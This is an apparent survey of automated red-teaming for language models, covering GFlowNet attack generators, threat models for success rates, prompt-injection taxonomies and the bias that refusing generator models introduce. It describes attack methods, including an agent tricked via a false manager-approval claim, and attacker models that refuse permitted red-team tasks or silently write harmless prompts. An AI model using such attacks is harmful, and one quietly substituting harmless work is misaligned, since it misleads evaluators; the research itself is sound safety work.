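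Because the scores are multiplied together, a high score on one can't make up for a score near zero on another. The similarity score applies only to the first attempt, and the difference score only to later ones. To measure difference, the researchers removed the part that reflected the prompt's goal from the numerical summary of each prompt's meaning, so that what remained would mostly reflect style. The shortness score was necessary because the attacker could otherwise raise its difference score by adding irrelevant text.

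The target was GPT-4 Turbo, and the attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response and style diversity, which is zero when all prompts have the same style. The curiosity reward is an earlier method that penalises prompts similar to those in previous batches.

| Attacker | Success rate | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Shown one example, no further training | 1% | 0.67 |
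| Rewarded for success and shortness | 96% | 0.05 |
| Curiosity reward | 69% | 0.21 |
| Multi-step, with style reward | 79% | 0.48 |

The multi-step attacker kept most of the success rate and recovered much of the variety. But the success rate counts any unsafe response. When the researchers checked whether each attack achieved its assigned goal, multi-step attackers succeeded only 3% of the time. These attackers had largely learned to trigger the general safety classifier regardless of their goals. The diversity scores can also mislead, since the curiosity attacker's prompts looked fairly uniform to the researchers who read them.

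Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) use a simpler safeguard in *Forewarned is Forearmed*. They delete prompts with similar meanings before each round of training, and report finding over 18 times as many failures in Llama 2 7B as earlier methods did, without losing variety.

A diversity reward spreads prompts out according to a chosen measure of similarity, regardless of where testers concentrate their efforts, so the variety of the prompts does not make them a fair sample. If testers spend 80% of their attempts on baiting messages, a representative set should contain many of them, but the reward penalises every one after the first.

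### Sampling in proportion to reward

Lee and colleagues replace maximisation with a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, a method for training a model to produce each item with a probability proportional to its reward. A prompt with twice the reward should appear twice as often. They define the reward as:

R(x) = exp( E[log c(x, y)] / β ) × p(x)^(1/γ)

Here c(x, y) is the judge's probability that response y to prompt x is toxic, E averages over the target's responses, and p(x) is the attacker's original probability for the prompt. β and γ set how strongly the attacker favours toxic responses and natural prompts. This has the same form as the ideal distribution for investigator models, so it fits the sampling view as much as the search view.

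As a side effect, averaging logarithms gives a prompt that fails only some of the time far less weight than its elicitation probability would. For example, if the judge scores a prompt's two responses at 0.9 and 0.001, the ordinary average is 0.45, but the exponential of the average logarithm is 0.03.

To train the attacker q, they minimise:

(log Z + log q(x) − log R(x))²

This is zero for every prompt only if q(x) = R(x)/Z, where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible prompts. Like the sum in Bayes' rule, Z is impossible to compute, so the attacker learns an estimate of it during training.

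Against Gemma-2b-it, this stage succeeded only 12% of the time. The researchers then gathered every prompt from training that passed thresholds for toxicity and naturalness, and retrained the original attacker on them. The success rate rose to 85%, and between 23% and 77% of the prompts worked on each of the ten other models. However, this second stage weights all the collected prompts equally, so the final mix of styles depends on how many prompts of each style the search happened to collect and no longer follows the reward.

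Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, attribute much of the difficulty in the first stage to the estimate of Z, and remove it by comparing prompts in pairs:

( log[q(x₁)/q(x₂)] − log[R(x₁)/R(x₂)] )²

If one prompt has ten times the reward of another, the attacker should write it ten times as often, whatever Z is. Pairs of prompts with nearly equal rewards are ignored, since the difference may be noise.

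The researchers compared this attacker with the original GFlowNet and with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. Each attacker generated 1,024 prompts for a small Qwen model. To count the distinct attacks, a program grouped successful prompts that had similar meanings. The last two columns show the success rates after the researchers trained the target to refuse one attacker's prompts.

| Attacker | Success rate | Distinct attacks | After training on GFlowNet's prompts | After training on Stable-GFlowNet's prompts |
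|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 91.7% | 3 | 0.03% | 0% |
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 18 | 4.7% | 0.03% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 134 | 22.5% | 0.75% |

The success rates are almost equal, but the number of distinct attacks differs by a factor of 45. Training on the narrower set left the target vulnerable to more than a fifth of the attacks in the broader set. The comparison appears to leave out the second stage of Lee and colleagues' method, so it may understate what the original method can do.

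Without a limit on fluency, neither kind of GFlowNet found any successful attacks, because the judge gave moderate scores to gibberish and the attackers converged on it. Kwon and colleagues therefore give no reward to prompts whose least likely tokens are too improbable. Their method treats all prompts that pass this test as equally likely beforehand, so it gives up the prior. They say their main aim is to find many kinds of strong attack, and that matching the whole distribution matters less.

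Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, applied the two-stage method to newer models, with Qwen3-1.7B as the attacker and Gemma 3 4B as the target. The success rate was 8% after supervised training alone and 79% after both further stages. The average similarity between prompts fell from 0.62 to 0.54, so the prompts became more varied as the attacker became more effective, although the researchers still consider 0.54 high. These results support the claim that the method can avoid the usual collapse, but they don't show whether it does better than reinforcement learning, because the researchers didn't train a reinforcement learning attacker for comparison.

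### Questions for a worst-case search

A worst-case search is well suited to questions about what is possible. If a developer claims that a model can't reveal its hidden instructions, one verified example refutes the claim, whatever the prompt looks like. A developer can also use the same search to compare a model before and after a repair, or to compare two defences, but the result applies only to that search. MixAT, for example, held up well against Best-of-N but poorly against inpainting.

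The shop's owner can't learn from the search how often customers will be insulted, or which fault to fix first. Suppose the search returns a scrambled string that elicits an insult every time. If the owner blocks the string, the failure rate stays at 1.17%, because no customer was sending it. Making the chatbot answer the comedy scene civilly would lower the rate to 0.27%, even though the scene is less likely than the string to elicit an insult.

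A search also needs someone to define the failure first. Casper and colleagues argue that this limits its value, because a developer with a good judge could use that judge to block bad outputs instead. Jones and colleagues had earlier pointed out that filtering also blocks harmless outputs and takes time that a robot or a car may not have. They add that a search can find failures that its objective only partly describes. Even so, a search for insults is unlikely to reveal that the chatbot also invents refund policies.

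## Do generated prompts resemble what human testers find?

A developer who wants to know what testers would find needs a fair sample of prompts, but a search for the worst input doesn't. A generator's output depends on its training data, instructions and sampling settings as well as on the target model. As evidence of what testers would find, a set of generated prompts is therefore like one tester's attempts, and we can't tell whether other testers would try the same things until we compare their prompts.

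### Changing the writer changed the ranking

An experiment on discrimination supports this view. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) ranked four chatbots by how often they gave toxic answers to hostile questions about women. Its testers used a method from 2022 in which a language model writes questions about an unnamed group and the testers then fill in the name.

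Seven models each wrote 1,000 questions after seeing the same ten examples. Four were versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and the others were Mistral-7B, Vicuna-13B and Flan-T5-XXL. The targets were chat versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2 7B. A classifier scored each sentence of a response for toxicity, and an attack succeeded if any sentence scored at least 0.2.

Llama 3 8B looked like the most toxic of the four targets across all seven writers' questions, but the least toxic on Mistral-7B's questions alone. A developer who happened to choose Mistral-7B to write the attacks could have released Llama 3 8B believing it was the least toxic.

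A short formula shows how this can happen. Write w(x) for the share of a writer's prompts that are x, and p_A and p_B for the elicitation probabilities of two targets. The difference between their success rates is:

rate_A − rate_B = Σ w(x) × [p_A(y|x) − p_B(y|x)]

If target A fails more often than target B on every prompt, the sum is positive for every writer. If A is worse on some prompts and better on others, the ranking depends on which prompts the writer favours.

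Suppose a rival shop's chatbot insults customers after 0.1% of parcel questions, 20% of baiting messages and 10% of comedy scenes. For the original chatbot, these rates were 0.1%, 2% and 90%. The table shows each chatbot's overall rate of insults when human testers write the prompts, in the proportions assumed earlier, and when a generator writes 80% comedy scenes and 20% baiting messages.

| Who writes the prompts | Original chatbot | Rival chatbot |
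|---|---|---|
| Human testers | 6.1% | 16.5% |
| Generator | 72% | 12% |

Both rows are accurate, yet they recommend different chatbots.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the reversal came from the writing models. Zollo and colleagues tuned each model's settings by hand to get more harmful questions, and the temperature, which controls how random the output is, ranged from 0.4 to 1.2. Chance can also change a ranking when the rates are close. With 1,000 questions, it can make two rates near 10% differ by almost three points.

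In a further experiment, the researchers sent hostile questions about gay people to two versions of Gemma 2, either alone or after up to five exchanges about school mathematics or medicine. The larger version looked less discriminatory than the smaller one when the question came alone, but more discriminatory after a conversation. A generator that writes only single messages would have missed this reversal.

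Zollo and colleagues recommend using several red-teaming techniques together. This makes the result depend less on any one writer, but the combined set still isn't a sample of what people ask. An average over seven writers weights them equally, and more than half of this panel came from the Llama family, so a different panel could have produced a different ranking.

### When success rates can be compared

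Chouldechova and colleagues compare such a ranking to a medical trial to show what it leaves out. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These figures describe the patients in the trial, but the claim that the new treatment works better also covers patients outside it, so the trial's patients must represent them. The comparison would also make no sense if one figure were for two-year survival and the other for three-year survival.

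A success rate is likewise an estimate of something beyond the test, which Chouldechova and colleagues call the attack success probability. Defining it requires a probabilistic threat model with three parts:

- the success criteria *s*, an ideal rule for whether a response to a given request is a failure
- the goal distribution *D*, which gives the probability of each harmful request
- the conditions *C*, which cover the attacker's resources, information and method

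If the attacker makes one attempt at each request, the quantity to estimate is:

α = P(s(R, G) = 1)

Here G is a request drawn from D, and R is the response the attacker gets under C. The test's list of requests stands in for D, and its judge stands in for s.

Two success rates are comparable if they meet two conditions. *Conceptual coherence* means that comparing the underlying probabilities would support the claim being made. *Measurement validity* means that the success rates accurately estimate those probabilities. A measurement can be accurate but still useless, as in Chouldechova and colleagues' hypothetical test that counts a response as unsafe if it contains the word "hibiscus".

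In the discrimination experiment, all four targets answered the same questions from a given writer, and the same classifier judged the answers, so the rates can be used to compare how the targets respond to Mistral-7B's questions. A claim about how the targets treat women in general would require a D and a C that describe the people who will use or attack them, and none of the writers' question sets was a sample from such a group.

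Trained investigators make it harder to compare models fairly, because results can depend on whether the attacker developed its method on the target or on another model. Li and colleagues' investigators did far better against the Llama model they had trained on than against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of that gap may reflect practice on Llama, so it doesn't measure how much safer Claude was.

Even when success rates are equal, the underlying faults can differ. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts at a range of temperatures. The average success rate of a single attempt hardly changed except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual prompts became much more varied.

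Suppose one target always fails on 20 prompts out of 100 and never on the rest, while another fails 20% of the time on every prompt. Both have a 20% attack success rate on single attempts. After ten attempts at each prompt, the first still fails on only 20 prompts, but the second fails at least once on about 89. The first target's developer can study those 20 prompts, but any persistent attacker could find the second target's weakness.

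Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, concludes that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how the testers elicit the harm, how they sample, the scoring rule and the threat model.

### Why ordinary queries don't stand in for attacks

According to Kaur, a test can predict a model's behaviour in use only if the test is large enough to detect the difference in question, its inputs represent those the model will receive, and good performance extends beyond the particular prompts tested.

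Readers might take the condition about inputs to mean that test prompts should look like ordinary user queries. A developer could check whether they do by converting a benchmark's prompts and logged user queries to numerical summaries of their meanings and measuring the distance between them. This would show whether the benchmark resembles ordinary use, but not whether it resembles an attack.

In the shop example, baiting messages make up 9% of ordinary traffic and 80% of the human testers' attempts. The total variation distance between the two distributions is 0.75, on a scale from zero to one. A prompt set that matched the traffic perfectly would therefore be a poor sample of what testers try. A set that differs greatly from the traffic might match the testers' attempts, but it might also match neither distribution.

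Ordinary queries are the right comparison for accidental failures, since most people who encounter them aren't looking for them. To make the comparison for deliberate attacks, the developer needs a record of attacks. A filter could pick some out of a log, but it would find the obvious ones more easily. It would probably keep the baiting messages and discard the comedy scene, which looks like a harmless request for fiction.

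Similarity between two benchmarks is also weak evidence that either reflects what attackers ask for. People with the same idea of a harmful request may have written both, or one may imitate the other's style. For instance, Li and colleagues had a language model write training targets in imitation of AdvBench, so a close match between those targets and AdvBench shows only that the imitation worked.

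Another possible remedy is to have the generator write as different people, such as a teenager or a nurse. If persona j gets a share w_j of the prompts, the generator's distribution becomes:

q(x) = Σ w_j × q(x | persona j)

This can add variety. In the shop example, a persona for an angry customer would probably produce more baiting messages. A survey of testers could also supply realistic values for the shares. But if persona j is a teenager, q(x | persona j) still describes what the generator writes when told to imitate a teenager, which may differ from what teenagers write. The developer would need prompts from real teenagers to check. The list of personas would also be limited to the people the developer thought of.

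### Counting techniques instead of successes

Another way to describe a set of attacks is to count its techniques. *AutoPI* does this for prompt injection with PIAtlas, a taxonomy that sorts attacks by how the writer builds the hidden instruction. The writer might fake the source of the text, claim authority or present the request as fiction. The taxonomy has six classes, divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. *Technique coverage* is the share of these that produce at least one successful attack.

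The method has a language model write one short attack for every sub-technique, then rewrite the ones that fail using a judge's feedback. The researchers compared it with three attackers built to succeed as often as possible. PIMiner uses a library of strategies, CtH trains an attacker with reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo has a language model revise attacks repeatedly. The researchers also tried rewriting only the benchmark's own fixed attack, without first writing one for each sub-technique.

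The target was Qwen3.6-35B, working as an agent on up to 949 scenarios from the AgentDojo benchmark. Each scenario combines a user's task with an attacker's goal.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes (of 6) | Techniques (of 34) | Sub-techniques (of 132) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attack | 10.4% | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| PIMiner | 57.3% | 6 | 22 | 48 |
| CtH | 84.1% | 6 | 21 | 38 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% | 5 | 21 | 38 |
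| Rewriting the fixed attack | 68.2% | 5 | 20 | 35 |
| Sweep with rewriting | 42.9% | 6 | 31 | 78 |

AutoDojo doesn't support the hardest group of tasks, so its success rate excludes them. The other success rates come from runs with similar amounts of computation, while AutoDojo's runs had about three times as much. The coverage counts for the three rival attackers come from longer runs.

The last two rows are the most informative because they use the same generator, judge and target. Switching from rewriting to the sweep lowered the success rate by about 25 points but raised the number of techniques from 20 to 31. A developer who looked only at the success rate would choose the setting that found fewer techniques. CtH, the most successful attacker, relied on a claim of authority in over 99% of its successful attacks.

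The comparison favours the sweep because the same taxonomy guides its search and scores the results. To check for this bias, the researchers had a model label the attacks from their text alone, without the attacker's name or the intended technique. They also compared equal samples of 98 successes. The sweep still covered the most techniques, but its lead over PIMiner shrank to 22.9 against 20.4. On measures that don't use the taxonomy, PIMiner's attacks were as varied as the sweep's according to one text-comparison model and more varied according to another. But the sweep's attacks were more varied on both measures in scenarios that the fixed attack couldn't break.

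The labeling model's safety filter blocked some requests, which excluded about 10% of PIMiner's successful attacks and 5% of CtH's from the labeling. So their true coverage may be slightly higher.

Technique coverage also depends on the target's defences. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the sweep succeeded with only nine of the many techniques it tried, because it broke only six of 97 scenarios. To learn what a generator can write, a developer should count the techniques in its attempts as well as in its successes.

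Another limitation is that each technique counts once, whether attackers use it every day or never. In the shop example, a generator that writes only parcel questions and comedy scenes covers two of the three kinds of prompt but only 20% of the testers' attempts. Weighting each technique by how often testers try it would reveal this gap, but requires data from human testers.

*AutoPI* reports two findings about such weights from earlier work on PIAtlas. Attackers who faced a live defence used faked sources, obfuscation and social engineering far more often than the attacks in curated collections do. And the typical curated attack combines three techniques from two classes, whereas the sweep targets one sub-technique at a time. A generator can therefore cover most of the taxonomy and still write attacks that people rarely write. The researchers also gave their generator information that real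 attackers seldom have, including the user's exact task, and they caution that their rates don't estimate the risk from real attackers.

### What training on clustered attacks did

The argument that developers should care about techniques depends partly on the training experiment that *AutoPI* cites from *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

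The researchers used Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as the target. An attacker trained with reinforcement learning wrote prompt injections against it. The researchers rewrote the runs in which the attacks worked to show safe behaviour, added them to a training set of fixed attacks, and fine-tuned the target on the combined set. Most of the generated attacks followed two templates. The success rate of InjecAgent, an unfamiliar family of attacks, then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%.

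In the rest of the paper's results, however, the average success rate across all the fixed attacks left out of training fell from 33.3% to 19.6%, and the success rate of a search that adapted to the target fell from 57.5% to 40.0%. These results appear to come from the same trained model, since the other figures in the two reports agree.

The rise for InjecAgent may also be due to chance. The study's fixed-attack tests used 420 cases. If all of them contributed to the InjecAgent figure, and the tests before and after training were independent, a change of five points would be about 1.6 standard errors, which is below the usual threshold for significance. The experiment is reasonable evidence that training on clustered attacks protects a model unevenly, but weak evidence that it makes a model more vulnerable to any attack. The training clearly reduced the model's ability to do its tasks when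 nobody was attacking it, with the completion rate falling from 61.9% to 49.5%.

He and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for variety. A language model described the strategy behind each attack, and a program tried to express that description by combining a few strategies from an archive. A judge scored how well the combination explained the attack, and the attacker earned more reward for lower scores. Unlike PIAtlas, the archive grew as the attacker found successful new strategies.

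To measure the effect, the researchers trained a new copy of the target on the attacks from each phase of the attacker's training. They then tested each copy with ChatInject, a family of attacks they had kept out of that phase. With the variety reward, ChatInject's success rate fell from 50% after the first phase to 20% after the last. Without the reward, the rate rose from 20% to 25%. This supports rewarding variety, but not strongly, because the two runs started 30 points apart and finished only five points apart.

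The archive began with fixed attacks from earlier research, so the attacker earned reward for differing from those attacks and from its own past successes, whether or not people use the new strategies.

### Putting people and generators on the same target

A researcher has to give a generator and human testers the same target, goals and limits to learn how much their prompts overlap. Comparisons between people and generators have usually measured something other than this overlap.

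Wichers and colleagues compared the success rates of generated prompts with those of crowdworkers' messages that were written to attack other chatbots. Zhang and colleagues came closer to measuring overlap by counting how many of their inverse model's most effective noun phrases did not appear in the crowdworkers' messages.

That count measures novelty, the share of the generator's output that people did not produce. It does not measure *recall*, the share of the human output that the generator also produced. A generator could write hundreds of new phrases and still miss the attack that people use most.

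To compare attackers fairly, scenarios must give them the same goal and access. *GreyZone* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of this kind for commercial and open-source red-teaming services. It has 46 scenarios in ten real agent applications, including an email assistant, a trading agent and a banking assistant. Each scenario fixes the security rule to break, what the attacker can see and do, and how many messages the attacker may send. A program then checks the application's records for the violation, without relying on the service's own verdict.

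This design holds constant much of what Chouldechova and colleagues include in a threat model, and it leaves the choice of attack to the service. The services the benchmark can connect to are Promptfoo, Dreadnode, PyRIT and DeepTeam. So far Zhou and colleagues have reported only two runs, both with Promptfoo.

In one run, Promptfoo had ten messages to make a coding agent reveal a secret key, and failed. In the other, it posed as an ordinary member of an office group and asked an assistant for figures from a confidential memo. The assistant refused several times but complied on the fifth and last message, after Promptfoo claimed a manager's approval and then told the assistant where to ask for the figures.

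A human fraudster might well try the same trick, but two runs are too few to establish how often the service's attacks resemble human ones, or how the four services rank. In the successful run, each message depended on the assistant's previous reply and might achieve little if sent separately, so a list of single prompts would be an incomplete record of an attack like this. Human testers could attack the same scenarios under the same limits, and their attempts could then be compared with the service's.

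### The recall test

With a record of human attacks, a developer can measure recall directly. The developer chooses testers and a target, and records every attempt they make. The generator must not see these attempts in training or as examples. Annotators then sort the attempts into groups by technique. Next, the generator writes a fixed number of prompts for the same goals, and the annotators assign those prompts to the groups without knowing who wrote them.

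If there are K groups, and r_k is 1 when the generator reaches group k and 0 when it doesn't, then:

recall = (1/K) × Σ r_k

weighted recall = Σ w_k × r_k

Here w_k is group k's share of the human attempts. Weighted recall estimates how much of the tester distribution the generator covers.

In the shop example, an investigator that follows Li and colleagues' objective with their weights for web text would write the comedy scene 99.7% of the time. A hundred of its prompts would have only about a 22% chance of including a baiting message. They would usually cover one group out of three, for a recall of 33% and a weighted recall of 5%. A hundred prompts from a generator that sampled the posterior would almost certainly cover all three groups, but that generator's success rate would be 70%, compared with 90% for the investigator.

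The result depends heavily on which human prompts the developer holds out. The comedy scene makes up 5% of the testers' attempts but 74% of their successes, so an investigator that writes only comedy scenes would have a weighted recall of 5% on the attempts and 74% on the successes. People tend to publish the attacks that worked, so a test based on public collections would often give the higher figure. Such collections may also be in the generator's training data, and then the test would partly measure what the generator has memorized. Testing on attacks that people wrote after the generator's training ended would avoid this problem.

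Measured coverage also depends on the size of the groups. PIMiner's successful attacks covered all six classes in PIAtlas, but only 65% of the techniques and 36% of the sub-techniques. The developer should therefore choose the groups before seeing the generated prompts, and make them small enough that one repair would usually address every prompt in a group.

Reaching a group is also a low standard, because one baiting message among a thousand prompts counts as much as 800. A generator with perfect recall can still get the proportions badly wrong. A developer who wants to estimate a failure rate from the set would have to compare the proportions too.

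### Human testers are also a selected sample

The main objection to the recall test is that the human attacks are not a neutral standard. Testers are the people who were available and willing, and their attempts reflect their instructions, their pay, their languages and the time they had. A dozen contractors might never think of the comedy scene, in which case a generator's score would be the same whether or not it found the scene. The difference between live attackers and curated collections of attacks suggests that a generator could score well against one group of people and poorly against another.

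This is a reason to state which group of testers the test used. It also suggests a baseline, without which a generator's recall is hard to interpret. The developer could have two teams test the target separately and measure what share of one team's groups the other reached. If the second team reached 60%, a generator that also reached 60% would be about as good a substitute for the first team as another set of people. If the second team reached 95%, the same generator would miss many groups that another team would find.

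Defenders of automated testing can also reply that its purpose is to find what people miss. Zhang and colleagues' new noun phrases support this, and so does the search view, since people can copy a machine-written attack after someone posts it. A generator with low recall can therefore still be useful, but finding a new attack doesn't make up for missing a known one. If a generator finds only the comedy scene, the shop's owner learns nothing about the baiting messages that testers send most.

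A developer can report separately the groups of attacks that both people and the generator found, those that only people found, and those that only the generator found. The groups that only the generator found support the case for automated testing. Those that only people found show what the generator missed, but their count alone doesn't show why. The generator may never have produced that kind of attack, or it may have refused to write it.

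## What is lost when the generating model refuses

Developers train most chat models to decline harmful requests, which often include requests to write an attack. When used as generators, these models decline some kinds of attack far more often than others, so refusals change the mix of prompts as well as reducing their number. Random refusals would leave a smaller test set that was still fair.

### Refusal as selection

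Suppose a developer asks a generator for attacks in the proportions in which human testers would try them. Write t(x) for the share of the testers' attempts that consist of prompt x, and r(x) for the probability that the generator refuses to write it. The share of x in the finished set is then:

q(x) = t(x) × (1 − r(x)) / Σ t(x′) × (1 − r(x′))

The sum runs over all prompts x′ and equals the fraction of requests that the generator fulfils. If r is the same for every prompt, it cancels, and the set follows the tester distribution.

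For example, the target output might be an insult from a bank's chatbot. Testers try to provoke it with teasing, threats and messages full of slurs. The generator refuses to write threats much more often than teasing, and messages full of slurs much more often than threats.

| | Share of testers' attempts | Generator's refusal rate | Share of finished set | Chance of an insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
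| Teasing | 50% | 10% | 72.6% | 2% |
| Threats | 30% | 50% | 24.2% | 10% |
| Slurs | 20% | 90% | 3.2% | 40% |

The testers would draw an insult with 12% of their attempts, but only 5.2% of the prompts in the finished set draw one, because slurs have nearly disappeared from it. If the developer counts each refusal as a failed attack, the rate falls to 3.2%, since the generator writes 620 prompts from 1,000 requests and 32 of those prompts draw an insult.

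Refusals don't always make the target look safer than it is. Write s(x) for the chance that prompt x succeeds and r̄ for the average refusal rate. Then:

rate in the finished set − testers' rate = −Cov(r, s) / (1 − r̄)

The covariance, Cov(r, s), is positive when the generator tends to refuse the attacks that work best, as it does here. If teasing instead succeeded 40% of the time and slurs only 2%, the testers' rate would be 23.4% and the finished set's rate 31.5%, so the chatbot would look worse than it is. Counting refusals as failed attacks cannot overstate the testers' rate, because it only removes successes.

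The sign of the covariance depends on whether the target handles well what the generator refuses to write. Safety-trained systems tend to agree about what is harmful, which is some reason to expect that it does. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared direct requests that a chat model had refused with those it had answered. In every harm category, four guard models, which screen messages for harm, together flagged the refused requests 1.13 to 1.88 times as often as the answered ones. But testers write attacks to get past a target's judgement, so agreement about direct requests may not extend to those attacks.

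### Dividing by the share that survives

A developer who knows the refusal rate for each kind of attack can correct for it. Each successful prompt gets a weight of 1/(1 − r), so that it also stands for the similar prompts that the generator refused to write. Survey statisticians do much the same for people who don't answer a questionnaire. With N requests, the estimate is:

testers' rate ≈ (1/N) × Σ 1 / (1 − r(xᵢ)), summed over the prompts that succeed

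In the bank example, 1,000 requests yield on average 9 successes from teasing, 15 from threats and 8 from slurs. Multiplying these by their weights of 1.11, 2 and 10 gives 10, 30 and 80. The total is 120 out of 1,000, which is the correct 12%.

Two thirds of that estimate comes from eight successes. One more or one fewer would move the result by a percentage point, and chance often produces five or eleven instead. The 95% range runs from about 6% to 18%. If the generator had written all 1,000 prompts, the range would have been about 10% to 14%, and matching that precision despite the refusals would take roughly ten times as many requests. The developer can reduce that number somewhat by asking for more slurs and fewer teasing messages, but would still need about 2,000 requests to obtain 200 slurs.

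The correction also assumes that, within each kind, the prompts the generator produces are as effective as the ones it refuses. Suppose half the slur messages succeed 70% of the time and the other half 10%, and that the generator refuses 98% of the strong ones and 82% of the weak ones. The average success rate is still 40% and the average refusal rate is still 90%, but nine in ten of the messages it produces are weak. The corrected estimate is then 7.2% instead of 12%. Dividing the attacks into finer groups would help, but each group would contain fewer prompts.

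If the generator refuses every request for slurs, then 1 − r is zero and there are no slur prompts to weight. The success rate for slurs could then be anything from 0% to 100%, as far as the developer knows. Teasing and threats contribute 4 percentage points and slurs contribute between 0 and 20, so the testers' rate could be anywhere from 4% to 24%. Sending more requests to the same generator would not narrow that range.

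### How often generators refuse

Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) give an early measurement in *HarmAug*. They needed harmful instructions to train a small guard model, so they asked Gemma-1.1-2b-it, a small safety-trained model from Google, for 10,000 of them in a plain request with examples. By an automatic count, the model wrote one only 13% of the time. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) reports a similar figure for GPT-4, a much larger model of that period, which refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. The paper doesn't give the number of requests, their wording or their subjects, so the 85% is weak evidence about how GPT-4 would behave on another developer's list.

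Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026), in *ATTCK-R*, used an attacker that plans a conversation of up to eight turns with a target instructed to refuse harmful requests. They tried Llama-3.3-70B as the attacker on 100 harmful goals and recorded its completion rate, the share of goals for which it produced a usable attack instead of refusing or stopping. Among the models they tried, only the Qwen-3 family complied across the full range of goals. The table shows the Llama attacker's completion rate alongside the share of goals on which the Qwen-3 attackers succeeded.

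| Target model | Goals that the Llama attacker completed | Goals on which the Qwen-3 attackers succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16% | 84% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 21% | 86% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 65% |

An attacker can't succeed on a goal for which it writes no attack, so its success rate can't exceed its completion rate. A developer who used only the Llama attacker would have measured a success rate of at most 16% on the first target, where a compliant attacker reached 84%. The 68-point difference would not reflect the target's defences.

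Across all the targets, the Qwen-3 attacker with 8 billion parameters succeeded on 76% of goals and the one with 0.6 billion on 65%. A 13-fold difference in size between two compliant attackers therefore mattered much less than refusal did. This comparison of refusal with skill is rough, since Rahman and colleagues also found the Llama attacker's completed attacks weak, perhaps because it refused to write the stronger ones. They propose varying the attacker and measuring both its completion rate and its success rate, but leave that experiment to future work.

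The selection formula requires refusal rates for each kind of attack, but the best available figures are for answering harmful requests, which is a different task from writing attacks. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) tested a range of models on direct requests in 14 harm categories and found that, on average, they declined 47% of requests for specialised advice, 91% of those about suicide and self-harm, and about 95% of those about violent crimes. If a generator refused to write attacks at the same rates, 100 requests in each category would yield 53 prompts on specialised advice and about five on violent crimes. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* found a narrower spread for its model, which answered 37% of requests about sexual content and 69% of those about fraud.

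Individual models also differ from the average. Versions of Claude Opus 4.6 declined only 50% of requests about weapons of mass harm, but every request in several other severe categories. A developer therefore can't use another model's refusal rates to correct a test set.

The attacker's refusal rate may depend on the target. Owiredu-Ashley had an attacker trained for red teaming hold 15 conversations of up to ten rounds, one for each combination of five goals and three targets. The attacker refused three times to write its next message, always against Gemini 3.1 Pro and never against Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2. The attacker reads the target's replies, and Owiredu-Ashley suggests that the wording of Gemini's refusals may have triggered what remained of the attacker's own safety training. If so, a target that refuses in a certain style would face fewer attacks than other targets and look safer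 as a result.

Three refusals are too few to establish this. If they fell at random among the pilot's 115 rounds, all three would involve the same target about one time in nine. The refusals probably had little effect on the results, since Gemini's conversations lasted 41 rounds in total and three of the pilot's four successful attacks came in the first round. The attacks succeeded in one of five conversations with Gemini and two of five with Claude, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

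### Harmless prompts in place of attacks

An open refusal is at least easy to notice. Rahman and colleagues' attacker must return several labelled fields, including a plan and the next message to send. When the Llama model declined in plain prose, the program couldn't read the output and the attack stopped. In other runs the model filled in every field correctly but wrote no real attack, then held long, harmless conversations with the target.

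This silent substitution affects the success rate in the same way as counting refusals as failed attacks. If the bank's generator replaced every attack it would otherwise refuse to write with a harmless question, all 1,000 requests would produce a prompt and 32 would draw an insult, for a rate of 3.2%. The log would contain no refusals, so the developer couldn't correct the rate for them and would have no sign that a correction was needed.

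Rahman and colleagues point out that a program can enforce the output format, which deals with the unreadable refusals. However, a model that must fill in the fields may fill them with something harmless, and refusals that the developer could have counted would become hard to detect. The researchers' efforts to reduce the harmless conversations did not make the Llama model usable.

Sometimes a transcript is ambiguous even to a careful reader. Rahman and colleagues print a failed attack whose goal was a guide to cheating in online exams. The attacker asked for neutral outlines and then for ways to identify and prevent cheating, and the target responded with advice on monitoring. Rahman and colleagues treat this as a target resisting repeated rewording, but it may simply have given a helpful answer to a question any teacher could ask. An indirect question can also be a step in a gradual attack,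 so an annotator has to check whether any message in the conversation moved towards the goal.

Attacks can also fade during a long conversation, which Owiredu-Ashley calls *attacker drift*. In early runs of 30 turns, the attacker began to copy the target's polite, helpful tone after about 15 turns. By the last ten, it was thanking the target for its insights and no longer pursuing its goal. Owiredu-Ashley's explanation is that the attacker had been trained on single messages, and as a long conversation fills up with the target's courteous text, the attacker continues in the same style. The pilot therefore limited conversations to ten rounds and instructed the attacker to stay on its goal.

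Drift has a different cause from refusal, but it affects the results in the same way. A developer who sees 30 attacks and no failures might conclude that the target withstands sustained pressure, even though half of those attacks may have applied no pressure. The paper describes drift from observation and doesn't count how often it happened.

A goal can change before it reaches the generator. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, had a large model turn each goal into specific examples, which they gave to the generator. For some goals, the examples strayed so far from the original that no attack, trained or untrained, was ever scored as a success, because the generator was trying to produce a different behaviour from the one the detector checked for. We can't learn anything about the target from a zero success rate on such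 a goal.

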